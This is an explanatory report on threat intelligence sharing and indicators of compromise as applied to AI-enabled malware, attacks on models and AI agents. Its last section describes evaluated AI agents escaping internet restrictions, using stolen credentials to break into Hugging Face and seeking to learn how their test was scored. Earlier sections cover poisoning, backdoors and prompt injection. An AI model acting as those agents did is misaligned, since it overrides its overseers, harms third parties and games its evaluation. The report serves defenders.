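# Indicators of compromise and threat intelligence sharing applied to AI incidents

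## What is an indicator of compromise, and how well does sharing it work?

An indicator of compromise, or indicator, is an observable trace of an attacker or an attack on a computer system that other people can search for. Examples include the fingerprint of a malicious file and the internet address of a server that an attacker uses to run an intrusion. Security teams collect these traces, analyse them together with what they know about attackers and their methods, and share the results as cyber threat intelligence. Attackers tend to use the same files, servers and methods against many victims, so evidence from the first victim can protect the rest. Companies, governments and volunteers have built data formats, membership organisations and a market worth billions of dollars around that idea. AI systems are now involved in intrusions as tools, as targets and sometimes as the intruder. In July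 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether threat intelligence sharing can handle AI incidents depends partly on how well it works for ordinary intrusions.

*Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) defines indicators as "observable artefacts relating to an attacker or their activities". The paper, usually cited as RFC 9424, is an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. The definition covers network addresses, domain names, certificates and file fingerprints, as well as attack tools and whole techniques, provided that they leave something a defender can observe.

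### From discovery to end of life

Paine and colleagues describe seven stages in the life of an indicator: discovery, assessment, sharing, deployment, detection, reaction and end of life. One example of an indicator is the address of a command-and-control server, the machine from which an attacker sends orders to compromised computers and receives data from them. An investigator discovers the address in a victim's network logs or extracts it from the malware. Extraction is quick if the attacker wrote the address into the code, but slow if the malware computes new addresses as it runs. Assessment then covers how recent the address is, who reported it, which attacker it belongs to and how certain these details are. Without this context, a recipient has little basis for deciding whether to log, monitor or block the traffic.

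The investigator then shares the address in an email, a blog post or an automated feed. Recipients deploy it by adding it to the list that a firewall or antivirus product checks. Detection happens when something in the traffic matches the list, and the reaction may be a log entry, an alert or a block. A match does not prove an attack, since the server may be a hacked machine that still does legitimate work. But it can start an investigation, which may turn up more indicators to share and deploy in the same way. Eventually the attacker stops using the address, or the hosting company gives it to another customer. Defenders should then delete the indicator, because it will mostly produce false alarms.

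### The Pyramid of Pain

Indicators can last anywhere from hours to years. They are usually ranked using David Bianco's blog post *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), which sorts them by how much trouble an attacker has when defenders stop the attacker from using them. The post was about a dossier that the security firm Mandiant had just published on a hacking group it linked to the Chinese army. Bianco saw defenders seize on the dossier's long list of domain names and show much less interest in its data on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved, and he thought their priorities were backwards.

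Hashes are at the bottom. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated string. An attacker can therefore change a hash with almost no effort. IP addresses, the numeric addresses of machines on the internet, come next. An attacker who uses an anonymising service such as Tor may switch addresses often without noticing. Domain names are slightly harder to change, because somebody has to register, pay for (even if with stolen money) and host them.

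The middle level holds network and host artefacts, the traces that an attacker's software leaves in traffic or on a machine. Bianco's example is a scanning program that identifies itself to web servers with a text string that differs from a normal one by a single space or semicolon. Once defenders block that string, the attacker has to work out what gave the program away and fix it. The next level is tools. Here defenders can recognise a tool in so many ways that the attacker gives it up and has to find or write another and learn to use it. The top level is tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which describe how an attacker works. For example, a defender might detect the reuse of stolen login credentials, whichever program the attacker uses to do it. An attacker who loses enough techniques has to learn new ones or quit.

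The upper levels are also harder for defenders to use. Paine and colleagues describe the pyramid as a trade-off between fragility and precision. A hash from a sound hash function identifies one file and practically never raises a false alarm, but it stops matching as soon as the file changes. An artefact or a technique survives such changes, so it can also match harmless software. The scanner's identifying string, for example, may come from a common programming library that honest programs use too. Defenders partly solve this by combining indicators, since two vague signs can be convincing together even when neither is convincing alone. The upper levels also take far more work to fill. In January 2023 the open exchange AlienVault held about 5.5 million file hashes of one common type, around 27,000 malware families and 631 attacker groups.

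The pyramid still shapes how defenders work. In 2023 MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, released a method for moving detection up it. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) gives the goal as detection that is both robust and accurate.

### One indicator, from company A to company B

Machines can exchange indicators only if they use the same format. The most common is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, call it the de facto standard and trace it to MITRE and the US Department of Homeland Security. A companion protocol, TAXII, carries STIX data between organisations over an ordinary encrypted web connection.

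The following case is invented. An employee of company A opens an email attachment that looks like an invoice and installs a program for stealing passwords. The company's analysts find the file, compute its hash and write a STIX 2.1 indicator. In shortened form, without the identifier and some timestamps that the standard also requires, it looks like this:

```
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "name": "Password stealer in fake invoice",
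  "pattern": "[file:hashes.'SHA-256' = '9f3c...e41a']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z",
  "confidence": 85,
  "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--(TLP:AMBER)"]
}
```

The recipient's software looks for anything that matches the pattern, in this case any file with that hash. The indicator applies from 2 November 2026, and the analysts put their confidence at 85 out of 100. The last line refers to a label that limits who may see the data.

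Company A uploads the indicator to a TAXII server that its industry's information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, runs for members. ISACs, usually one per industry, date from a May 1998 directive in which President Clinton encouraged the private owners of critical infrastructure to pool information about threats. A 2015 US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, later gave companies legal protection for such sharing. Company B belongs to the same ISAC. Its software fetches the new indicator and passes the hash to the antivirus program on every laptop. When the same fake invoice reaches an employee of company B that afternoon, the program blocks it, even though nobody at company B has analysed it.

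The label belongs to the Traffic Light Protocol, or TLP, which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains. Recipients may share TLP:CLEAR information with anyone and TLP:GREEN information with the wider community. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* reserves TLP:RED for the individual recipients. TLP:AMBER lets recipients share information on a need-to-know basis within their organisation and with its clients, while TLP:AMBER+STRICT, in FIRST's wording, "restricts sharing to the organization only". The official text of RFC 9424 by Paine and colleagues swaps the definitions of these two easily confused labels, and a verified erratum now corrects it. In the invented case, company B may warn the customers whose computers it looks after, but it could not do so if company A had chosen TLP:AMBER+STRICT.

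Now the attacker adds one meaningless byte to the end of the file. The program still steals passwords, but its hash is new, the pattern no longer matches, and the next copy runs on company B's laptops. Even a one-bit change produces a very different hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by one bit, begins 185f8db3. Similarity hashes, which stay close when a file changes slightly, would still connect the two versions of the program, so Bianco places them higher up, at the level of tools. The address of the server that receives the passwords would also connect them, if company A had found and shared it.

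### What measurement has found

Researchers have found that shared indicators capture little of the world's malicious activity. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, collected hourly data from 47 feeds of IP addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes, some free and some paid, mostly between December 2017 and July 2018. To measure coverage, they needed an independent record of attacks, which they had only for indiscriminate scanning of the internet for weak spots. The record came from a "network telescope" in San Diego, which monitors more than 16 million largely unused addresses and so detects most of the machines that scan this way. Over three months it recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses, of which all the scan feeds together listed 1.7%. Even among scanners that hit more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, coverage was around 10%.

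The feeds also overlapped little. Of the addresses listed for scanning, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for password guessing and more than 97% for the other four categories, which included malware and spam. Data from 2016 showed similarly little overlap.

Even expensive feeds overlap little when they track the same attackers. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a part of the market where a year's subscription costs roughly $100,000 to $650,000. One of the researchers became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both. The vendors both claimed to track the same 22 attacker groups, but their indicators for those groups overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average, depending on the type of indicator. This weakens the argument that feeds differ because each watches a different part of the internet, and that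 subscribing to many would therefore work well. At least one of the vendors, and probably both, was missing most of what these groups used.

Delay varies with the type of indicator. In the data of Li and colleagues, most scan feeds ran a median of one to three days behind the telescope. When both of Bouwman's vendors listed the same indicator, the slower one was on average more than a month behind, though this rests on a few dozen cases. Jin and colleagues gathered about 6.4 million distinct STIX objects that ten public sources had shared between October 2014 and April 2023. They compared the dates with those on VirusTotal, a service that checks submitted files and links with dozens of antivirus engines. Of the web addresses, 72% appeared in STIX form on the same day as on VirusTotal or earlier. File hashes were much slower. The two sources that listed the first known sample of the WannaCry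 ransomware did so 96 and 109 days after it first appeared on VirusTotal. Jin and colleagues also cite a finding that 54% of malware samples are active for only 24 hours. For those samples, a hash that arrives after three months can only show who was hit.

False positives matter most to defenders who block automatically. Since nobody has a complete list of what is malicious, Li and colleagues listed addresses that should not be in a feed and counted how many were. Of the 47 feeds, 21 contained addresses of consistently popular websites, including one that listed GitHub and another that listed Dropbox. A company that automatically blocked everything in either feed could have cut its own staff off from that service. This method catches only blatant errors, so the true rate must be at least as high. Jin and colleagues checked whether any VirusTotal engine agreed that an indicator was malicious.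 At least one did for 97% of web addresses, 51% of IP addresses and 40% of domain names. Some of the rest may be real threats that the engines miss, or addresses that were once malicious and have since changed hands.

Expiry dates would help with the second problem, but only 1.4% of indicators in the newer STIX 2 data had one, and 4.2% had the type of marking that holds a TLP label. In the older STIX 1 data, 0.09% of indicators included a rule that detection software could apply directly. Among objects meant to name an attacker, 19% named malware or a technique instead. The format has fields for nearly all the context that an assessment needs, but the people who fill it in mostly leave those fields empty. Li and colleagues found a cruder version of the same problem, with many entries described only as "malicious" or "suspicious".

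This is partly because writing a good indicator takes work. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, surveyed 18 practitioners in five organisations who regularly produce and share threat intelligence. Fifteen relied on scripts to parse their data, 13 relied on manual analysis, and only three used large language models. Seventeen worried about exposing private or company information when they share, 13 struggled to find the relevant events in noisy logs, and 10 found it laborious to match what they saw to standard lists of techniques. The sample is small, and all five organisations have dedicated threat intelligence teams, so a company without one probably finds the work harder. A better format would not remove the fear of exposure, because practitioners must remove a victim's hostname but keep an attacker's, and the two look alike. Vasan and colleagues also tested three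 recent language models on parts of this work. The models separated malicious traces from ordinary system activity better than fixed rules did, but recovered only a fraction of the indicators in the evidence.

Customers of paid threat intelligence are less concerned about gaps in coverage than researchers are. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who use it and found that they cared more about saving analysts' time than about catching every threat. They preferred small, well-chosen feeds because these raise fewer false alarms, and many valued the vendors' written reports as much as the indicators. One interviewee, at an oil and gas company, said that information often came sooner from the industry's own network than from paid providers. This is only one person's account, but it supports the ISAC model, which the feed studies barely examine.

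### The case for sharing anyway

Paine and colleagues accept that indicators are fragile but defend them on other grounds, mainly their low cost. An indicator is a short piece of text that may take a skilled team days to find, but once the team shares it, thousands of organisations can use it, including those without such a team. Their example is a small manufacturer that makes one critical component for a large contractor. The manufacturer is worth attacking and cannot afford much security, but it can load the contractor's indicators into the security products it already owns. Old indicators are also useful because a company can search its stored logs for them and discover a break-in it missed.

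They also argue that nobody should rely on one indicator. If an attacker recompiles a program, its hash no longer matches, but blocking the domain name can still stop the program from reaching its server. When British authorities and industry partners investigated APT33, a group that analysts regard as state-sponsored, they circulated 9 hashes and email subject lines, 5 IP addresses and 7 domain names. An attacker would have had to change all of them to evade a defender who used the whole set.

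This argument answers the coverage figures fairly well, since a defence that stops a few percent of attacks at almost no cost is worth having, as long as nobody mistakes it for a complete one. It is a weaker answer to false positives and missing context. These problems hurt small firms most, because they have nobody to sort good indicators from bad, and small firms are the ones the argument is meant to help. The central claim, that shared indicators stop real attacks, also rests on experience more than on data. Paine and colleagues report that indicators for Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool popular with criminals, have been effective in protecting British public bodies, but they give no figures. The feed studies by Li and colleagues and Jin and colleagues do not settle the question either, because they measured what feeds contain and not what happens when recipients use them.

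Paine and colleagues point out that attackers don't always change an indicator, even when it is easy to change. Many reuse a file or a server because nothing has forced them to stop, and a defender who ignored the known hash would let in an attacker they could have blocked. Fragility also varies among indicators of the same type. The hash of a lure document made for one phishing campaign may be useless by the next, while the hash of a scouting tool that never contacts the attacker's servers can stay useful for much longer.

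## Do indicators still work against malware that uses AI?

Changing one byte of a file gives it a new hash. If an attacker has a language model rewrite a piece of malware before every use, each version has a new hash that won't appear again, so sharing it protects no one. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the November 2025 edition of Google's recurring report on how attackers use AI, describes an early attempt at this found by Google's security researchers. The program, PROMPTFLUX, requests new versions of its code from Google's Gemini model.

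PROMPTFLUX is a dropper, a program that installs other software, and it hides behind a decoy installer. One version prompts Gemini every hour to rewrite the entire program so that antivirus products won't recognise it. PROMPTFLUX was far from finished when Google found it in June 2025. The malware's author had disabled the self-rewriting function in some samples, and Google saw no sign that the program could compromise a victim's device or network. Google shut down the accounts and other assets behind it. Google's report names the Gemini model that the program requests, the log file where it stores Gemini's answers and one of its lure files, but it has no list of hashes or domains.

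The program constantly rewrites itself, but its instruction to Gemini requires each new version to keep the same access key and rewriting routine, because the program could not rewrite itself again without them. Defenders could search for that key to connect versions that otherwise have little in common, unless the rewriting also disguised the key.

Malware also changed its own code long before language models existed. Virus writers had automatic mutation tools by the early 1990s. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* lists PROMPTFLUX under "polymorphic code", an existing entry in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attacker techniques. And if about half of all malware samples are active for only a day, as a finding cited by Jin and colleagues suggests, most hashes were nearly single-use already. Defenders would lose little if hashes stopped working completely. They would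 lose much more if AI made it easy and cheap for attackers to change the indicators higher up the Pyramid of Pain, because defenders rely on those being difficult and expensive to change.

### What AI makes cheaper

The best evidence that this is happening comes from a September report by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly Ukrainian and European government, military and diplomatic bodies. Its AI agents monitored whether security products were detecting its malware. When one was, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, then prepared it for use. Other automated workflows chose and registered domain names and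 set up servers for phishing emails. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

Attackers could always replace domain names fairly easily, but their tools used to be hard to replace. Anthropic says "AI has inverted the cost back onto defenders", but adds "at least in theory". It does not say how long the group took to rebuild its tools or how long the new versions went undetected. Some of the group's malware also froze security updates on the victim's computer, so a newly shared signature would not have reached that computer, however quickly someone wrote it.

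The group's techniques were much more familiar. It abused a legitimate sign-in process for cloud email, redirected hotel guests' traffic to its own servers and tricked people into running malicious commands. Microsoft had already described the hotel method in July 2026. A defender who watched for altered network settings, or for unknown devices joining the company's accounts, had a chance of catching the group whatever its malware looked like. So AI seems to have made indicators less useful up to the tools level of the pyramid, but there is less evidence that it has done so for techniques, at the top.

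AI-written code can also leave traces of its own. The May 2026 edition of Google's report covers CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain filler code, written by a language model, that makes them look harmless. CANFAIL still has the model's comments explaining which blocks do nothing, and LONGSTREAM checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. The February edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes similar traces in COINBAIT, a kit for building fake cryptocurrency sites. Its wordy log messages repeatedly begin with the same label, which Google treats as a unique fingerprint of the kit. An attacker who reads the report can delete the label, as they can any artefact in the middle of the pyramid.

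### Malware that calls a model while it runs

PROMPTSTEAL, which Ukraine's computer emergency team CERT-UA calls LAMEHUG, was the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. In June 2025 Google found APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using it against Ukraine. The program poses as an image generator while it sends prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model hosted on Hugging Face. It runs the Windows commands it gets back without checking them, collects system information and office documents in a folder, and sends them to the attackers' server. Newer samples disguise the code better and communicate with the attackers through a different channel, so somebody was still developing it.

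Google's November report prints two of the prompts in full, along with the model's name and the path of the collection folder. Cato Networks (2025), a security company, lists file names of several variants from CERT-UA's alert.

PROMPTSTEAL uses a model to write its commands, but its prompts specify what the commands must do and where the results must go, so its behaviour barely varies. Splunk's *Analytics Story* on the malware therefore recommends an alert for when a series of standard Windows information commands runs and files then accumulate in the folder the prompts specify. MITRE ATT&CK describes the malware's actions using techniques already in its catalogue, such as looking up the current user and the network configuration. For defenders who already monitor behaviour, PROMPTSTEAL is fairly ordinary data-stealing malware.

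File hashes work less well against HONESTCUE, which Google described in its February 2026 edition. The malware gets the source code for its second stage from Gemini, then compiles and runs it in memory. This second stage, which downloads and starts more malware, is never saved to disk, so there is no file to hash. Google thinks one person or a small group was still testing the idea, partly because all the samples on VirusTotal came from a single submitter. With this edition, Google published indicators in a free collection for registered users, which is much more useful to other defenders than the scattered details in the November report.

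The May edition adds PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that the security company ESET discovered. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen and receives taps and swipes to perform, so it can navigate the phone without a human operator. Google found no apps containing it in its official store.

Google has since published two more editions. Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), which covers the September edition, reports that criminals and state-sponsored groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which accompanied the November edition, describes a shift to autonomous attacks.

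### Searching for prompts and keys

Malware that calls a commercial model usually has to contain three things that older malware did not: a prompt, the address of the model service, and an API key, the secret string that identifies the account to charge. Analysts can search for all three, and *LABScon25 Replay* describes how Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro did so at SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne.

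Their first method identified each provider's keys by their recognisable structure. OpenAI's keys, for example, contain a fixed, encoded identifier. The researchers wrote rules in YARA, a common language for describing patterns in files, and ran them over a year of files on VirusTotal. They found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys. Their second method searched programs for prompts and used a small language model to judge whether each prompt was malicious.

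According to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most of the 7,000 programs containing keys were non-malicious software whose developers had accidentally leaked their own keys. A key inside a program is therefore a weak sign of malware by itself, and the researchers needed the prompts to identify the malicious programs.

The combination did find previously unknown malware, including MalTerminal, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of a machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports that MalTerminal calls a service address that OpenAI retired in November 2023, so its author probably wrote it before then, which may make it the oldest known malware of this type. There is no evidence that anyone used it in an attack, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for security testing.

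Prompt searches can miss malware whose prompts look harmless. HONESTCUE's prompts, for example, ask for a short program that downloads and runs a file, which an honest developer might also ask for. Google considers it unlikely that anyone would judge the prompts malicious without knowing where they came from, so a classifier looking for bad intent could easily miss them. Once an analyst has identified the malware, though, the exact wording of its prompts is a good indicator for finding other copies.

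### Cutting off access

If an AI provider learns that malware contains one of its API keys, it can revoke the key. Unlike sharing a hash, this immediately cuts off model access for every copy that depends on the key, even on machines whose owners have never heard of the malware. Threat intelligence is therefore especially useful to share with providers, since one report can disable a whole malware family.

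Attackers have several ways around this. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new key and new server addresses while it is running, so revoking one key only interrupts it. Others use stolen keys. Google describes a black market in them, and Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so that the traffic blended in with the real owners'. Google also saw Chinese-linked groups using tools that pool many accounts or register new ones automatically.

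Some services require no key. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists free ones that need no account, and suggests that PROMPTSTEAL benefited from Hugging Face's free tier. Google thinks PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen access tokens. Intezer says nobody has established whether the malware carries a token or registers one when it runs.

Defenders cannot simply block the addresses of AI model services, because too much legitimate software uses them. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, also found malware that disguises messages to its own control server as requests to a language model. A more useful signal is an unexpected program contacting a model service, such as a supposed document viewer on a computer where nobody uses AI tools.

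The provider has no control over attackers who run the model themselves. PromptLock, a proof of concept for ransomware, uses gpt-oss:20b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, so no company can revoke access to it and there is no commercial key to find. Dongaonkar found in *AI Meets Ransomware* that the program still contains fixed prompts, so one of the three traces remains. A second may remain in an older form, because if the model runs on the attacker's server, the malware has to contact that server, whose address is an ordinary indicator. If the model runs on the victim's computer, somebody has to get a file of more than ten gigabytes onto it. Malware can also use AI tools that the victim has already installed, as does QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer described in Google's November 2025 report.

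None of these traces exists when the attacker uses AI only to write the malware. The programs that GTG-20006's agents rebuilt did not need to contain a prompt or a key, because the model did its work before the malware reached anyone. Anthropic could see that work only because the group used Claude. If the group had run a model on its own machines, the victims would have received the same kind of malware and no provider could have warned them.

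### How well security products detect it

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected the samples and searched for them in data from the company's customers. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and the company's products detected all 12. Most of the other 393 were demonstrations, material for testing security products, or conventional malware with an AI brand in its name. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but does not help it evade detection.

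The figure of 12 shows that known AI-related samples were rare among these customers, but it does not measure how well products detect malware that a model keeps rewriting. Unit 42 searched by hash. Malware that a model had rewritten for each victim would have had a different hash every time, so the search would have missed it whether or not the products caught it. The study also covers only one company's own products, and its customer data ends in June 2025, the month in which Google found PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. It also uses "AI-enabled" very loosely. The most widespread sample, which reached more than 50 organisations, was a fake recipe app. Measuring how well products detect constantly rewritten malware would take a test with many working rewrites of the same program and products from several companies.

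In the study, the recipe app at first looked legitimate because it had a valid digital signature. The products caught it through three signs that don't depend on having seen the file before: its signer was unusual in the organisations concerned, its contents looked packed or encrypted, and it behaved maliciously when run in isolation.

### The dispute over Anthropic's espionage report

Attackers who let AI agents operate existing tools may not need new malware. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case from September 2025. A group that Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, mostly with open-source security tools. The report contains no indicators of compromise.

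Security researchers quickly objected to the lack of indicators in Anthropic's report. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes a LinkedIn post by the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who wrote that "The report has no indicators of compromise" and that the techniques were off-the-shelf and already had detections. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a consultant known as Kostas T, who complained that Anthropic "didn't give defenders a single IOC", and a specialist called djnn, who said such reports normally include domain names, file hashes, phishing addresses and the tools involved. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without indicators, defenders cannot tell whether they were victims too.

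BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) says that Anthropic did not answer the publication's requests for technical details. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others that have sharing agreements with it, and had chosen not to make them public.

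Sharing threat intelligence with only some organisations is normal, and labels such as TLP:AMBER exist for it. It answers the charge that Anthropic gave defenders nothing, but it does little for other organisations. It also leaves the public unable to check a striking claim by a company with an interest in how people see its product. Indicators can be published even when attackers use AI. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published indicators for a group it believed was using language models.

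Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* takes Anthropic's side, while granting that such reports are partly marketing. It argues that only model providers can see this kind of activity, so without their imperfect reports there would be none. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but she wanted to see prompts, code samples and the points where the model failed. Those details would do more than a list of addresses to help defenders learn how an AI-run intrusion works.

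Anthropic's September 2026 report lists indicators for several groups, including the internet addresses that attackers worked from, the Telegram groups where they collected stolen data, and the package names of malicious apps.

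## What counts as an indicator when an AI system is the target or the cause?

The Telegram groups and malicious apps in Anthropic's list lead back to people who used AI as a tool. Attackers also target AI systems, in which case defenders need to recognise a bad model, dataset or prompt. An AI system can also do the damage itself, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, or cause harm without breaking into anything.

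### Attacks on models, data and prompts

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and some uploads are malicious. Pickle, a common format for saving models, lets a file run code when someone opens it, so a model file can deliver ordinary malware. Other attackers tamper with what the model learns. For instance, they can add poisoned examples to its training data to build in a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger.

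*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews what defenders could share about such attacks. Its clearest examples are ordinary indicators: the hashes of four files from two malicious Hugging Face repositories, the repositories' names and an associated IP address, all taken from the security company ReversingLabs. Existing tools can handle these. A STIX indicator carries the hash of a model file just as it carries the hash of a password stealer, and a company can search its download records for a repository's name. SecuriTricks published file hashes for attacks that used Hugging Face repositories in this way in *Poisoning the well* (May 2026).

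These indicators also have the usual weaknesses. For a different set of nine malicious models, Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce four IP addresses from the security company NSFOCUS. Two have no recorded attacks, and the last recorded attack from a third was in December 2019.

Poisoned data is harder to describe. A dataset's name and hash are enough once somebody has identified it as poisoned. To find a poisoned dataset that nobody has reported, defenders would need to know what poisoning looks like. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest "unusual dataset patterns" and suspicious model weights as indicators, but leave future research to determine which signs show that somebody has tampered with a model.

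Prompts have the opposite problem because they are easy to describe but just as easy to change. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them. The exact wording is a searchable indicator, but it is near the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain because an attacker can reword the prompt and keep the effect. One public collection of 199 prompts for getting around a model's safeguards consists of 70 originals and 129 paraphrases. A classifier trained on many examples could catch paraphrases, but the public examples vary in quality. One set of 602,000 has no labels to distinguish attacks from other text. Techniques are at the top of the pyramid, and MITRE describes those used to attack AI systems in ATLAS, a counterpart to ATT&CK.

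STIX has no standard object for a model, a dataset or a prompt, but it allows extensions, and Cisco has proposed extending STIX and TAXII to AI threats. A shared format would make these indicators easier to exchange, but reworded prompts would be just as hard to match.

### Matching a model that has changed

An exact hash often fails to identify a model that somebody has saved again, because a new file format, different metadata or slightly rounded weights will change the hash even if the model behaves as before. A little extra training also changes the hash, and may leave a backdoor in place.

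A similarity hash is meant to still match after such changes. In the version that Krawczyk and colleagues call deep hashing, software extracts features of the model, such as its weights and architecture, and turns them into a short string of zeros and ones. Similar models get similar strings. The software reports a match when the number of positions at which two strings differ, called the Hamming distance, is no higher than a chosen threshold.

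Here is an invented example with 12-digit codes:

| Model | Code | Distance from the known malicious model |
|---|---|---|
| Known malicious model | 1011 0010 1101 | 0 |
| The same model after a little extra training | 1011 0110 1100 | 2 |
| Honest model built from the same base model | 1001 0011 0111 | 4 |
| The malicious model after heavy retraining | 1110 1010 0001 | 5 |

No threshold classifies all three models correctly. At a threshold of 2, the software flags the lightly changed copy and doesn't flag the honest model, but it misses the heavily retrained copy. At a threshold of 5, it flags both copies but also flags the honest model.

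Looser thresholds also produce more matches by chance. Of the 4,096 possible 12-digit binary codes, 79 are within distance 2 of the malicious model's code and 1,586 are within distance 5. If unrelated models had random codes, the tighter threshold would flag about 2% of them and the looser one about 39%. Real systems use much longer codes, which makes chance matches rare. Longer codes are less effective at preventing false matches with related benign models, because developers build many models by adapting the same few base models. A backdoored model may resemble the benign model it came from more closely than it resembles any other malicious one.

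Krawczyk and colleagues also suggest adapting TLSH and LZJD, similarity hashes that malware analysts already use. They tested none of these proposed methods on malicious models, so it is unclear how many the methods would catch or how many benign models they would flag.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It used ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and tried to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got around this restriction from 8 July through a service that supplied them with software packages. They then found login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online, and used them to get into Hugging Face.

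The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI and Hugging Face believe the agents were looking for the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. It also found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

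Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July (quoted in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. But the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym.

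Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company discovered the intrusion through a correlation between several security alerts, which it sorts with a language model. The company then had AI agents go through the attackers' action log to reconstruct the timeline, extract indicators, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally expect. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run itself.

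Hugging Face was also lucky to retrieve some of the agents' own logs, since few victims get to read their attacker's records. The logs were on a computer outside both companies that the agents had taken over to use as a base.

### What the indicators were good for

The agents controlled the compromised machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face. Each machine checked the dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there. The agents also used other public services and moved between them. Hugging Face could not easily block its own site, and most companies have legitimate uses for such services. Elastic, which sells detection products, notes that this kind of moving command and control "rarely leaves a stable IOC domain forever".

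Rescana's *OpenAI Autonomous Agent Exploits Hugging Face Data Pipeline* lists huggingface.co as an indicator of compromise, along with the address for reporting security problems to Hugging Face and the domains of two websites that had written about the breach. A program or a hurried person seems to have collected every address in the source material, because Rescana cites Hugging Face's own announcement as the source for huggingface.co, and the other domains also belong to pages that Rescana used as references. The agents' use of Hugging Face for their commands doesn't seem to be why the domain was listed. Rescana advises readers to validate the list before enforcing it. A company that loaded it straight into a firewall would lose access to Hugging Face's models, much as the feeds that listed GitHub and Dropbox could have cut off those services.

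The full name of the dataset would have been a far more precise indicator than the domain. But it would have been useful mainly to Hugging Face, because an encrypted connection normally reveals only the domain to a firewall.

Outsiders could find some of the agents' files. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes two public repositories that the security company found through its monitoring during the incident. HiddenLayer catalogued 544 objects that the agents had uploaded in under nine hours, including stolen data, dozens of tool families and four different command-and-control programs. Hugging Face automatically sends uploaded files to VirusTotal, so VirusTotal's subscribers could get them too. Hashes would have identified these files, but agents that write four programs for one job in a day will probably not reuse them for long.

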